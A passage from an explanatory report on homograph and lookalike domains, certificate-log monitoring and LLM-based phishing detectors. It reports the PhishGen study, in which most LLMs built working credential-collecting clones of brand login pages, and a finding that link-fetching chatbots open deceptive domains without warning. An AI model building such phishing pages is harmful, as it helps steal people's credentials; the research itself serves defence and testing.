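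Attackers had many unregistered lookalike names to choose from. Liu and colleagues swapped one character at a time in the top 1,000 names, using a published list of similar characters, and produced 42,671 names that scored above their threshold, of which only 237 were registered. To test whether a seller would object, they tried to register ten homographs through the registrar GoDaddy, which accepted all ten. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, has since issued guidelines that restrict mixing scripts. According to Punycoder, these took effect for registries of generic endings in April 2025, but a rule of one alphabet per name still permits names like Zheng's.

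Yazdani, van der Toorn and Sperotto, in *A Case of Identity* (2020), tested whether a better table would find more homograph domains. They merged the Unicode table with a second one, corrected some odd entries and added missing characters. They ran all three tables on daily records of domain names from January 2018 to November 2019. On average, the new table found 2.97 times as many homograph domains as the existing ones. It covered 2,627 characters that resemble a basic Latin one, compared with 2,236 in the Unicode table, so the gain came more from which characters it covered than from how many. Many entries in the Unicode table are punctuation marks, which rarely appear in domain names, and the table lacked some characters that often do.

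To separate suspicious names from innocent ones, the team then compared each homograph's technical records, such as the addresses of its web and mail servers, with those of the plain-Latin name it resembled. The score was the share of records that differed. A score of 0 suggested that one owner held both names, and a score above 0.9 counted as suspicious. Of the 53,323 names they flagged, 337 (0.63%) later appeared on a blocklist, on average 21 days after being flagged.

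The 21-day lead applies only to those 337 names. If the blocklists were complete, the method's precision would be under 1%, and a defender who blocked every flagged name would mostly block harmless ones. The blocklists were certainly incomplete, and Yazdani and colleagues suspect that blocklist operators pay little attention to IDNs. But the method compared every registered name, not only famous brands, so it would also flag an accented word and its unaccented version if two unrelated businesses owned them. The researchers describe its output as a list for further investigation.

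Some homographs attract visitors. Punycoder cites a 2022 study in which Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, observed 6,670 active homograph domains in 32 days of traffic. During that time, 29,071 devices looked up at least one of them.

### How well browsers have handled them

Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, ran over 9,000 test cases against five desktop and two mobile browsers, in versions from January 2015 to April 2020. Every browser had weaknesses in its rules, and Chrome had gone back to allowing some homographs it once blocked. Punycoder gives the results for 1,855 real homograph names. Chrome converted 64.1% of them to Punycode, Safari 9.7% and Firefox 6.1%. These figures describe browsers that are now more than six years old. They also reflect differences in policy as much as in detection ability, as Mozilla's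 defence of the Turkish `ı` shows.

Ullrich (2025), in *Getting a Better Handle on International Domain Names and Punycode*, thinks internationalized domain names (IDNs) are probably less of a problem than some people claim, because Chrome and other popular browsers are selective about displaying them. He adds that network administrators can easily find IDNs in traffic, where they all begin with `xn--`, and then look for ones that mix alphabets.

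In *BEYONDGLYPH*, a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Miao, Li and colleagues tested current versions of 26 browsers, 12 social media apps and 17 LLMs with five kinds of deceptive domain name that do not rely on swapping single letters. They counted a product as vulnerable if it opened such a name without a warning. All 26 browsers were vulnerable to at least one kind, as were 9 of the 12 apps and all 13 of the LLMs that could retrieve web pages. The team also found that 29 of 34 services that hand out subdomains didn't check the requested names at all.

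The poster counts a browser as vulnerable if it fails on just one kind out of five, which is a low bar, and it doesn't measure how many people the names would fool or how often criminals use them. It does show that rules for single characters cover only part of the problem. Seventeen vendors have acknowledged the findings, so some of the gaps may close.

The LLM result describes a different kind of failure. A model that fetches a page processes the characters of the address, not their appearance on a screen, so it isn't misled by letters that look alike. Someone who opens a lookalike domain in Chrome may get a full-page warning, but someone who asks a chatbot to summarise the link sees only the chatbot's answer, which may repeat the fake page's claims.

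### How often people notice

Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, showed 94 Americans web addresses without any email or page and asked which site each one led to. They were right about 93% of the real addresses, 69.8% of the misspelled ones, 52.7% of the homographs and 25.8% of those with a familiar name in a long chain of subdomains. Yet 91 of the 94 had said they knew how to read a web address.

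About four in ten participants saw the addresses with the aids that browsers provide, including Punycode for names that mix alphabets and darker text for the domain. They identified 61.1% of all addresses correctly, compared with 56.1% for the other participants. The 52.7% for homographs probably overstates how well people do in everyday life, because the instructions told participants to examine the addresses and warned that some would be hard to read. Reynolds and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only 32% of participants looked at the address bar.

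*URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people encountered addresses within emails. In the main study, 1,573 American participants played employees of a fictitious company and worked through an inbox of 14 emails, three of them phishing. The control group used an ordinary email program. Other groups had to complete a task after clicking a link and before the site opened, such as confirming the address or retyping the domain they wanted to visit.

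The control group followed the link in 74.5% of phishing emails, and in 79.2% of those with a misspelled domain. Some of these misspellings replaced a plain letter with a similar-looking letter or digit, which makes them homographs that Punycode cannot expose. The control group followed 61% to 91% of the links in emails using the four domains of this type, depending on the domain. Each of these four figures is based on only about 20 emails, so the differences between them mean little.

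These rates are far too high to describe real inboxes, because the researchers told participants to click the links in emails unless something seemed suspicious, and deliberately made the phishing emails look real. The differences between groups are more informative. People who saw the address again in large type and had to confirm it followed 57.8% of the misspelled links, which suggests that part of the problem is inattention. Those who had to retype the domain followed only 17.1%. Retyping works even if people notice nothing, because they tend to type the name they expect, and the software then reports that it differs from the real destination.

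But retyping took about ten seconds, and participants given any of the new tasks handled 82.1% of the legitimate emails with links correctly, compared with 90.6% in the control group. How well retyping worked also depended on the reader. When the team repeated the study with 300 people each in Germany and Japan, those who retyped misspelled domains followed 7.7% of the links in Germany and 41.3% in Japan. Lain and colleagues think familiarity with the Latin alphabet matters, though the Japanese participants were also older. The people who would benefit most from IDNs in their own script may therefore also be the easiest to fool with a fake Latin address.

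### Does AI matter much here?

AI makes little difference to either side in this part of phishing. An attacker doesn't need a language model to swap letters, since Liu and colleagues produced tens of thousands of convincing names with a published list and ordinary code. Defenders rely mostly on fixed rules, which run on the user's own device and take very little computation per name. A neural network could find confusable characters that the tables lack, but someone could then add those characters to the tables, so browsers wouldn't need to run the network.

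Better recognition would not fix most of the remaining weaknesses. Browser makers must decide how many legitimate Turkish or Russian domain names they are willing to display in garbled form to stop a few fakes, and registrars and subdomain services must decide whether to check names at all. AI has so far added one new weakness, chatbots that open links without showing users a warning.

AI may be more useful when a domain name's meaning is deceptive. Besides the homographs, Liu and colleagues found 1,497 IDNs that combined a well-known brand name with words in another language, much as combosquatting does in English. The brand name is spelled correctly in these domains, so comparing letters cannot show whether the added words make them deceptive.

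## Can certificate logs expose phishing domains before the messages arrive?

Nobody can list every name that joins a brand to another word, but an attacker usually has to make the chosen name public before using it. Browsers expect an encrypted connection, which requires a TLS certificate, and issuers enter nearly every new certificate in a public log. A company that reads the logs can learn of `example-login.test` before any customer receives the phishing message, but it has to recognise that name among millions of harmless ones logged the same day.

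### Why phishing sites need certificates

A site without a certificate can still send its pages over unencrypted HTTP. But in October, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it opens such a connection. Most victims of a phishing page without a certificate would therefore see a warning first.

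*Can a TLS Certificate Be Phishy?* (Hageman, Kidmose and colleagues, 2021) cites APWG figures showing that the share of phishing attacks using HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, rose from 10% in early 2017 to 84% in late 2020. Certificates cost attackers little or nothing, because the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt gives them away and automates the process. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing websites, Let's Encrypt issued the certificates in 68.0% of the phishing scans outside free hosting, compared with 38.3% of the harmless ones.

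### How a name gets into the logs

Certificate Transparency was a response to security failures in 2011, when attackers obtained certificates for domains they didn't control, including `google.com`. Public logs let domain owners spot certificates they never requested. A phishing certificate isn't fraudulent in this sense, because the attacker does control `example-login.test`, but it still appears in the logs, which is a useful side effect.

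The name gets there in five steps:

1. The attacker, or the hosting company's software, asks a certificate authority for a certificate. A certificate authority is an organisation that browsers trust to issue them.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the name, for example by looking for a particular file on the site.
3. The authority sends a draft, called a precertificate, to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp as proof that it has added the entry or soon will.
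4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome has required proof of logging since April 2018, and Apple since October 2018.
5. The log publishes the entry. According to a reply to Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (2026), a newer type called a static log usually does so within a minute.

Issuers probably create between 10 and 20 million certificates a day. The logs receive many more entries than that, because issuers send each certificate to several logs and often log both the draft and the final version. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, counted about 18 billion entries from July to September 2026, or nearly 200 million a day, according to *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). CertObserver's *When are TLS certificates renewed, and how often after expiration?* gives a better idea of the real number, with 316.6 million certificates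 expiring in May 2026, or about 10 million a day. Let's Encrypt, which issues roughly half of all certificates, often issues 10 million a day by itself, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025).

Most of these are renewals. CertObserver found a later certificate with exactly the same list of names for 72% of its sample. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets out a cut in the maximum lifetime from 90 days to 45 by February 2028, so renewals will become more frequent. A monitor that stores the names it has already checked can skip renewals.

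### What a monitor does

Suppose ExampleCorp runs a program that reads each new certificate log entry, extracts the domain names and discards known ones. It searches the rest for `example`, likely misspellings and versions with lookalike characters, then scores each match. Phishing Catcher, an open-source tool, combines several signs into its score and adds points if the certificate comes from Let's Encrypt.

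The program or an analyst then opens the pages with the highest scores. If one copies ExampleCorp's login page, the company reports it to the hosting company, the registrar and the operators of browser blocklists. Often there is no page yet, so ExampleCorp can check again later or block the name on its own network, but a registrar may be reluctant to cancel a name that has not been used in an attack. Registrars are slow even with proven cases. Lim and colleagues found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after they appeared on a blocklist.

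It is unclear how much warning this gives, because nobody appears to have measured the typical time from a phishing site's certificate to its first victim. Hageman and colleagues measured something close, whether the certificate came before the blocklisting, for phishing domains reported up to February 2020. The logs held a certificate older than the first blocklist entry for 75.66% of the domains. Some of those certificates might have belonged to a previous owner, so the team also counted only certificates from the 35 days before the listing, which lowered the share to 56.13%. An expired `.com` name is unavailable for at least 35 days before a new buyer can register it, so whoever owned the domain when it was listed probably requested these certificates.

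Even these figures look too high, because 4,235 of the 10,000 phishing domains in the sample had no certificate and the percentages can only cover the rest. As a share of all 10,000, they fall to between 32% and 44%. The share should be higher today because few phishing sites now use plain HTTP.

A phishing site's certificate may be issued before the site is blocklisted but after the first victim arrives. In Oest and colleagues' data, attackers tested their pages about an hour before the first victim arrived, and detection came almost nine hours after that victim. If the attackers had their certificates by the time they tested, a monitor that read the logs every few minutes would have had about an hour to act. Lim and colleagues' median of 16.3 days from registration to blocklisting doesn't help narrow down this estimate, because attackers may register a name long before they request a certificate.

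### Do phishing certificates look different?

If phishing certificates had recognisable features, a monitor could catch phishing domains whose names don't imitate a brand. Hageman and colleagues looked for such features in 10,000 phishing domains, 10,000 popular domains and 10,000 little-known `.com` domains with no record of phishing. They calculated how strongly each group relied on each issuer and type of certificate, weighting all domains equally.

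| | Phishing | Popular | Little-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 46.2% | 15.7% | 61.5% |
| cPanel, a web-hosting control panel | 33.5% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Certificates that verify only control of the domain | 92.9% | 49.4% | 92.0% |

Phishing domains differ sharply from popular domains, but apart from cPanel they resemble little-known ones. A detector that treated Let's Encrypt certificates as a warning sign would flag small harmless sites more often than phishing sites.

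Shared certificates were not much more useful. One certificate can cover many domains, so a criminal might use one for a whole campaign. The team found 608,934 certificates that covered a phishing domain and at least one other domain, but just 0.9% of these covered only phishing domains. Many of the others came from companies such as Cloudflare, which put unrelated customers on the same certificate.

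Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, reached a similar result for Denmark's `.dk` ending, where no single feature separated phishing domains from ordinary small sites. They compared 762 phishing domains from a blocklist with 1,260 popular and 2,000 little-known ones. About 94% of the phishing certificates and 95% of those for little-known sites were valid for about three months, compared with 76% for popular sites. About 20% of the phishing names contained one hyphen, compared with about 5% of the popular names, but little-known names overlapped with the phishing ones here too.

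Pelekoudas and colleagues could find certificates for only 35% of the phishing domains, and they suspect that their data source was incomplete. They also sorted the domains by the type of organisation each name suggested. Local businesses were the largest group, with 140 domains, compared with 25 for finance and 14 for delivery companies. They conclude that phishers target local businesses. But another 63 names looked like personal websites, which are an odd thing to imitate. Many of these domains may be real small sites that attackers hacked, which would also explain why their certificates look like those of small sites.

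The one clear difference between the certificates of phishing sites and popular sites is already disappearing. Popular sites were more likely to have certificates that lasted about 13 months, but industry rules have capped new certificates at 200 days since March 2026 and will cap them at 47 days from 2029.

### Adding a domain's history

AlSabah, Nabeel and colleagues (2022) got better results in *Content-Agnostic Detection of Phishing Domains using Certificate Transparency and Passive DNS* by combining certificates with other records, including passive DNS. Passive DNS is a record of domain lookups collected by sensors around the internet. It shows which servers a domain has pointed to and how often people have looked it up, without identifying them.

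The team calculated more than 80 features of each domain from its certificates, passive DNS records and name. Some describe a pattern over time. About 30% of the phishing domains with several certificates had obtained them almost back to back, compared with 0.3% of the harmless ones. Phishing domains were also more likely to show signs of a change of owner. The team trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the votes of many decision trees, on 12,000 phishing and 12,000 harmless domains. They drew the harmless ones from the logs instead of a list of popular sites, which made the test much harder and more realistic.

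The domain name alone gave a false-positive rate of 24%, the certificate features 9.8% and passive DNS 5.9%. Combining all three lowered the rate to 0.3%, with a detection rate of 90% and a precision of 98%. These last three figures would fit a test with about six harmless domains for each phishing one. With equal numbers the precision would be 99.7%, but neither mix resembles that of the certificate logs.

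The earlier precision example also applies to a million new domain names instead of messages. With 1,000 phishing names among them, a detector that catches 95% of the phishing names has a precision of 8.7% if it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless names and about 49% if it wrongly flags 0.1%. In the first row of the table, phishing is ten times more common. The other two rows use rates that AlSabah and colleagues measured.

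| Detector | Phishing names per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| Brand-name matcher: detects 17.7%, wrongly flags 8% | 1,000 | 177 | 79,920 | 0.2% |
| All features: detects 90%, wrongly flags 0.3% | 1,000 | 900 | 2,997 | 23.1% |

The first row shows that choosing better names to examine can help a defender as much as cutting the detector's false-positive rate tenfold. If a monitor examines every certificate, the base rate of phishing is well below 0.1%, because Interisle's 1.5 million phishing domains a year come to about 4,200 a day among more than 10 million certificates. Among newly registered names the rate is probably nearer 1%, with about 1.2 million phishing names among nearly 85 million registrations a year.

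The brand-name matcher compared names with hundreds of well-known brands. One false alert was for a harmless marketing site whose name contained `google`. A company that searches only for its own name would get far fewer alerts, unless that name is a common word or very short.

AlSabah and colleagues also tested their full system on live data. It processed 4.4 million names a day in batches of about 32,000, and removing popular sites and names on shared hosting left around 25,000 per batch. In one batch from January 2021 it flagged 492 names. The team checked these by hand and judged 21 to be harmless, a precision of 96%. Within a week, Google's Safe Browsing list and the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that pools results from dozens of security companies, had flagged 320 of the rest. If only those 320 are counted as phishing, the precision was 65%. Most of the other 151 imitated famous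 brands or used evasive techniques, and some were parked, for sale or under construction, so calling them phishing is partly a prediction.

Finding 471 phishing names in one batch is also surprising. At that rate the system would have found about 65,000 a day, roughly 15 times the daily number Interisle counted four years later. The batch may have been unusual, or the same names may appear in many batches. One phishing domain, for example, obtained 225 certificates in under 19 months.

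The laboratory result has another weakness. The team downloaded every certificate ever issued for each known phishing domain, probably including some issued after the attack began. A monitor that checks a domain minutes after its first certificate has much less history.

### Phishing names that never reach the logs

The logs don't help if the attacker uses a name that someone else's certificate already covers. Many free hosting platforms secure all their customers' pages with one wildcard certificate. A certificate for `*.hosting.test`, for example, also covers `example-login.hosting.test`. The log contains only the wildcard name, so a new phishing page adds no entry.

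*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) identified more than 31,400 phishing addresses on 17 free website builders. These platforms also help attackers because some companies' security systems trust every address under a base domain such as `pages.dev`, as Strutt and Piscitello explain. Their 2026 study found that phishing on accounts under such domains grew.

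AlSabah and colleagues left names under subdomain providers out of both their training data and their live test, because the certificate describes the platform and not the customer. Hacked sites are another gap, because their names appear in the logs but give no hint of phishing. Subdomain providers and hacked sites together accounted for roughly three in ten attacks in Interisle's 2025 count, and certificate logs would have offered little help against these.

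Some platforms get a separate certificate for each customer, so the customers' site names appear in the logs. Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta (2026), in *Phishing in the Noise*, tested whether detectors could work on such platforms. They compared phishing and harmless sites on free platforms with phishing and popular sites elsewhere. For each feature they calculated the correlation ratio η, which is 0 if the feature has the same average in both groups and 1 if the group completely determines its value.

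The number of subdomain levels was the feature most closely tied to being on a free platform (η = 0.54), and certificate lifetime was the feature most closely tied to phishing (η = 0.31). Squaring these values shows that being on a free platform accounted for about 29% of the variation in subdomain levels, while being a phishing site accounted for about 10% of the variation in certificate lifetime. Many apparent signs of phishing were therefore signs of the hosting company. A long name with several dots may look suspicious next to a bank's main address, but legitimate sites on free platforms have such names too. The team also tried two existing certificate-based detectors on free-platform sites alone and found them hard to apply directly.

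Shorter certificate lifetimes will probably weaken the phishing signal further. The platforms are better placed to catch these pages because they can see every new one, but Strutt and Piscitello note that many struggle to find and remove disguised scripts quickly.

### Tracing a campaign with language models

AlSabah's classifier judges each name separately, although attackers often launch many similar sites together. The system in *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) starts from one suspicious address and searches for the rest of the campaign. It consists of seven LLM agents, programs in which a language model chooses each step and runs other software to carry it out. All seven use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have since surpassed.

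A supervising agent assigns the work. Four others look up past scans of the address, the domain's history, other sites on the same server and the certificates. A sixth agent decides whether the findings point to a campaign, and a seventh writes search rules to find the campaign's other pages.

In the team's worked example, the first page imitates no brand. The supervisor requests the history of the server, which had hosted a page imitating a known service weeks earlier. The certificate is short-lived and from an ordinary issuer, which proves little by itself. The sixth agent concludes that the attackers are reusing their server. The seventh writes a rule that matches any page on that server if it either imitates the same service or dates from a particular period.

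The system targets cloaking, in which a phishing site shows its fake page to victims and something harmless to security scanners. The team tested it on 103 campaigns with 6,020 addresses, which JPCERT/CC, Japan's national computer emergency team, had confirmed between January 2023 and March 2025. Scanners could not retrieve the phishing page for 77% of the addresses.

Starting from one address per campaign, the rules matched a median of 100% and a mean of 93% of the campaign's known addresses. They also matched 77,391 addresses not in the original data, 80.5% of which were later flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's 90 scanners. A flag from a single scanner is weak evidence, and the remaining 15,000 or so addresses could be well-hidden phishing or innocent sites that shared a server with criminals. Each analysis took about a minute and cost about 25 cents.

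In the 85 campaigns with hidden pages, PhishLumos detected all the starting addresses, while an earlier LLM-based detector that reads the page caught 34%. Both did well when the page was visible. PhishLumos wrongly flagged one of 1,000 harmless sites, but these were mostly corporate and top-ranking sites, which are the easiest to tell from phishing. With only one error, the true error rate could also be several times higher or lower.

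Chiba and colleagues report that the system produced its rules a median of 192.8 hours, or about eight days, before JPCERT/CC confirmed an address. They must have reconstructed this lead from archived records, because GPT-4.1 came out after the last of these campaigns. The agents may have used links that nobody could have seen when the attack began, so it is unknown how early the system would warn of a new campaign.

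The agents are more flexible than the earlier pipelines. AlSabah and colleagues had to choose their features in advance, and they recommend retraining the classifier regularly. An agent can decide to investigate a dead page through its server, then write a rule for a trick that nobody had anticipated. In one case, the system wrote a rule based on the error message a site used to turn scanners away.

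Testing the rules mattered even more. The system normally writes 7 to 10 candidate rules, tries each on a sample of real data and discards the overly broad ones. When the team had it write a single rule without this check, median coverage fell from 100% to 2.2%. Removing the certificate agent cut mean coverage from 93.0% to 60.2%, so certificates helped link sites even though they rarely identify phishing on their own.

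The experiments don't show how much of this requires a language model. All three rival systems rely on page content, so they were bound to fail when it was hidden. The team did not compare PhishLumos with a simple program that groups sites by shared server, certificate and registration date. Such a program might find many of the same campaigns, though someone would have to write and maintain its rules.

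The system costs 25 cents an address, so checking all 10 to 20 million certificates issued each day would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. A cheaper filter or a user's report therefore has to supply the starting address.

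## What do language models add to making and recognising lookalike domains?

LLMs probably add little to making misspelled and homograph domain names, which ordinary programs could list long before LLMs existed. They might help more with combosquatting, where they could suggest words that suit a particular company, country or time of year.

Nobody appears to have measured whether such names fool more people than names attackers think of themselves. Any gain is unlikely to be large, because an attacker needs only a few names for a campaign, words like "login" are obvious choices, and most of the phishing domains in Interisle's count contained no brand name.

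### Building the fake page

LLMs may help attackers more with the phishing page than with the domain name that leads to it. In *PhishGen*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLMs to copy the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo and to write the server code that collects what a visitor types. They ran the resulting pages, entered made-up credentials and checked whether the code stored them. They also examined 64 real phishing kits aimed at the same four companies, from an APWG collection covering July 2021 to March 2025.

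The models refused few requests, and 28,121 of 30,192 attempts produced a page that displayed properly.

| | Pages by 14 LLMs | Real kits |
|---|---|---|
| Worked all the way to collecting the credentials | 38.7% | 57.8% |
| Showed the brand's name | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Showed a recognisable logo | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| Caught by Phishpedia, a detector that recognises logos | 15.5% | 53.1% |

Success rates differed widely between models. GPT-4.1 produced working pages 89.7% of the time, compared with 79.1% for Llama 4 and 70.9% for Gemini, so all three beat the kits. But the team could not test 13 of the kits, because nobody had filled in the address that receives the stolen data. Excluding those raises the kits' rate to 72.5%, which only GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 beat. An attacker doesn't need a high average, because at a success rate of 38.7%, at least one of three attempts would usually work.

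Most failures were in the server code. The most common was a page that accepted the login but didn't save it. Models have become much better at programming since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so today's best would probably fail less often if they didn't refuse. GPT-5, the newer of the two OpenAI models in the test, refused between 12% and 24% of requests, depending on the brand. When it answered, it mostly produced a generic login page that didn't name a company. Four "uncensored" models, which lack the usual restrictions, almost never refused but built some of the worst pages.

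The team also had 61 people compare generated pages with the real ones side by side. They rated the similarity 2.02 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4.1 scored highest with 3.05. This is a harsh test, since a victim doesn't have the real page open. The participants did not rate the kits, so the study can't show which kind of page would fool more people.

The choice of brands matters more for judging what AI adds. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose famous companies, because a poor copy of an obscure one might only mean that the model had seen little of it in training. But attackers can already get phishing kits for famous companies. An LLM would be most useful for copying a site that no kit covers, such as a regional bank's, and APWG's rising count of imitated brands suggests that attackers are choosing such targets. Whether LLMs copy these sites well is still untested.

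### Comparing the brand with the domain

Phishpedia is an example of reference-based detection, which looks for a mismatch between the brand a page shows and the domain it sits on. Suppose a page at `example-login.test` displays ExampleCorp's logo. The software proceeds as follows:

1. It takes a picture of the page and identifies the brand, usually from the logo.
2. It looks up which domains belong to that brand.
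3. It compares them with the page's own registrable domain.
4. In some versions, it also checks whether the page asks for credentials.

If the domain isn't one of ExampleCorp's, the software raises an alert. The method doesn't depend on how the name is spelled, so it also works against the many phishing domains that don't imitate a real one, such as strings of random letters.

The weak point is the brand list in the second step, which people have to compile and update. Phishpedia and a related detector, PhishIntention, came with a list of 277 brands. APWG counted 941 imitated brands in the second quarter of 2026.

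### Replacing the list with a language model

An LLM is trained on a large part of the web, so it can often name a company's domain without a reference list. *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents PhishLLM, a detector based on this idea that uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

PhishLLM uses one program to read any letters in a webpage's logo and another to describe the logo's shape and colours. GPT-3.5 then uses this text to identify the brand's domain. Because the model sometimes invents an answer, PhishLLM searches the web for images of that domain's logo and rejects the answer if none matches. Next, GPT-3.5 judges from the page's text whether the page asks for credentials. If it doesn't, PhishLLM clicks the button most likely to lead to a login form and repeats the check on the new page.

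To handle companies that own several domains, PhishLLM also treats a page as legitimate if Google has indexed its domain. This assumes that phishing sites rarely last long enough to become established. PhishLLM skips this check for web-hosting services, where strangers share one well-known domain.

The team compared PhishLLM with the two older detectors on 90,000 sites they collected over 30 days from a feed of new certificates, and on 2,773 pages from public lists of phishing sites.

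| | PhishLLM | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed phishing pages among the 90,000 new sites | 1,340 | 178 | 107 |
| Precision on those sites | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Share of the 2,773 listed pages detected | 88% | 66% | 47% |

Of the 1,340 pages, 1,105 imitated brands that were not on the older detectors' list. Judging by these figures, PhishLLM also raised about 70 false alerts among some 88,000 harmless sites, a false-positive rate of roughly 0.08%. In a sample of 3,000 sites, all labelled by experts, it detected 70% of the phishing, though that sample probably contained only about 60 phishing pages. At these detection and false-positive rates, PhishLLM's precision would fall from 95% to just under half if one site in a thousand were phishing, which is still good for such a rare event.

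The language model explains only part of PhishLLM's advantage over older detectors. An add-on called DynaPhish uses web searches to extend the older detectors' brand list automatically. In a laboratory test with 6,075 phishing sites, it raised Phishpedia's detection rate from 43.9% to 74.0%, close to PhishLLM's 75.0%. In a week of live testing, however, PhishLLM found 132 phishing pages, while PhishIntention with DynaPhish found 72. PhishLLM also cost less, at $6.14 per 1,000 sites compared with $11.50. Web searches accounted for about $5 of the $6.14.

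PhishLLM's accuracy also depended on the checks around its language model. Without the logo search, it recognised slightly more brands, but 22% of the brands it named were wrong, compared with none when the search was included.

### Judging the name alone

PhishLLM needs a web page to analyse, and a lookalike domain may not have one yet. The system in *DomainLynx* judges a domain by its name alone. For each new name, it finds the most similar of 100,000 popular domains, then groups the names that resemble the same one. It sends the names to an LLM in batches of about 100, and the LLM lists only those that look like imitations.

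Each batch also contains four names with obvious answers. If the LLM gets one wrong, the system reruns the whole batch. The system checks that the company domain named in each answer exists, so that a brand the LLM invented doesn't trigger an alert.

The system detected 94.7% of 1,649 known lookalike domains with Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model with downloadable weights, and 96.2% with GPT-4o. The supporting steps helped weaker models most. GPT-3.5 detected 49.5% without them and 89.9% with them, while GPT-4o improved by three percentage points. The test set contained no harmless domains, so the test could not measure the false-positive rate.

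The team then ran DomainLynx with Llama-3-70B on 2.1 million domain names first observed in January 2024. It flagged 34,359, of which 68.4% were combosquatting, while a set of fixed rules from earlier research flagged 13,989. But the rules covered only the 1,000 most popular sites, and DomainLynx linked just 4,930 of its detections to those sites, so its whole lead came from less popular brands. The rules may even have found more imitations of the top 1,000, unless many of their matches were mistakes or DomainLynx attributed the same names to other brands.

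It is also unclear how many of the flagged names were malicious. At least one of VirusTotal's scanners flagged 27.8% of them, about the same share as for the rules. The team visited all 34,359 names more than a month later and found no clear sign of a legitimate service on any of them. That rules out many false alerts, but a domain without a legitimate service may be parked or empty, as most of the lookalikes in *Squatspotting* were.

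The main advantage of screening names with an LLM is its low cost. Processing the month's names cost $57.50, while PhishLLM would have cost nearly $13,000 for the same number of sites. A defender could therefore use an LLM to screen names, then check the pages of only the suspicious ones.

### Can a model tell who owns a domain?

Recognising which brand a domain name refers to doesn't show who owns the domain. Companies register misspellings of their own names to keep them from attackers, and they buy new domains for products and campaigns. A detector that flags these domains blocks real customers.

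In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) tested two models from Google and two from Anthropic on 36 heavily phished brands. For each brand, they collected up to 50 domains it owned and up to 50 it did not.

The models were fairly good at recognising brands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right one from memory for 89% of the domains. But when asked whether a brand owned a particular domain, the four models wrongly answered no for 74% to 92% of the domains it did own. They answered no to almost everything, so they also seldom approved an attacker's domain.

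Web searches did not help much, partly because the search tool often failed. Access to WHOIS records did help. These public registration data show when someone registered a domain and, unless the owner hides it, who that was. With these records, the models wrongly rejected 20% to 33% of the brands' own domains. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both tools, wrongly rejected 295 of 1,498 brand-owned domains and wrongly approved only one of 1,795 others.

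The improvement with WHOIS records comes partly from the test's design, since the team had used them to decide which domains each brand owned. The failure without the records is more convincing, because ExampleCorp's own `example-login.test` would look exactly like an attacker's, and even a larger model could not tell them apart from the name alone.

### Where small trained models do as well

Some detectors look only at the web address and check whether it resembles a phishing address, without comparing it to any brand's domains. A small model trained on labelled examples can match or beat a large general one at this task.

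Trikilis, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection*, tried to improve LLMs' answers by having them break the question of whether a web address is phishing into smaller ones. After answering each one, the model estimates how likely the address is to be phishing. It stops when the estimate is clearly high or low, or after ten questions. The team measured the results with the F1 score, an average of precision and detection rate that is 1 for a perfect detector.

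Averaged over four models and three collections of addresses, the method scored 0.904, compared with 0.873 for a single question that included an example. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 0.962. URLTran, a much smaller model that the team trained on labelled addresses, scored 0.99 in every comparison. On test sets that are half phishing, Gemini therefore made nearly four times as many mistakes as URLTran. URLTran had an advantage because its training examples probably came from the same collections as the test addresses. An LLM needs no labelled examples, which could make it more useful when attackers change their habits.

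Scores like these are much lower when phishing is rare. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*. On 10,000 addresses, half of them phishing, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. On sets of 1,000 addresses with only ten phishing ones, the researchers reported precision between 0.54 and 0.64. Each of these figures averages the precision for phishing addresses with the precision for legitimate ones, which is almost 1 when nearly every address is legitimate. The precision for phishing alone must therefore have been between about 7% and 28%, so at least seven in ten alerts were false.

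LLMs have a clearer advantage when they are given the page itself. Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, gave several models the address, code and screenshot of 19,131 phishing pages from 2024. They compared the models with two other detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, and also ran all the detectors on 243 genuine sites. The last column below applies the measured rates to a case where one page in a thousand is phishing.

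| Detector | Phishing pages detected | Genuine sites wrongly flagged | Precision at one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 7 (2.9%) | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 15 (6.2%) | 1.4% |
| Phishpedia | 35.2% | 6 (2.5%) | 1.4% |
| PhishIntention | 27.9% | 1 (0.4%) | 6.4% |

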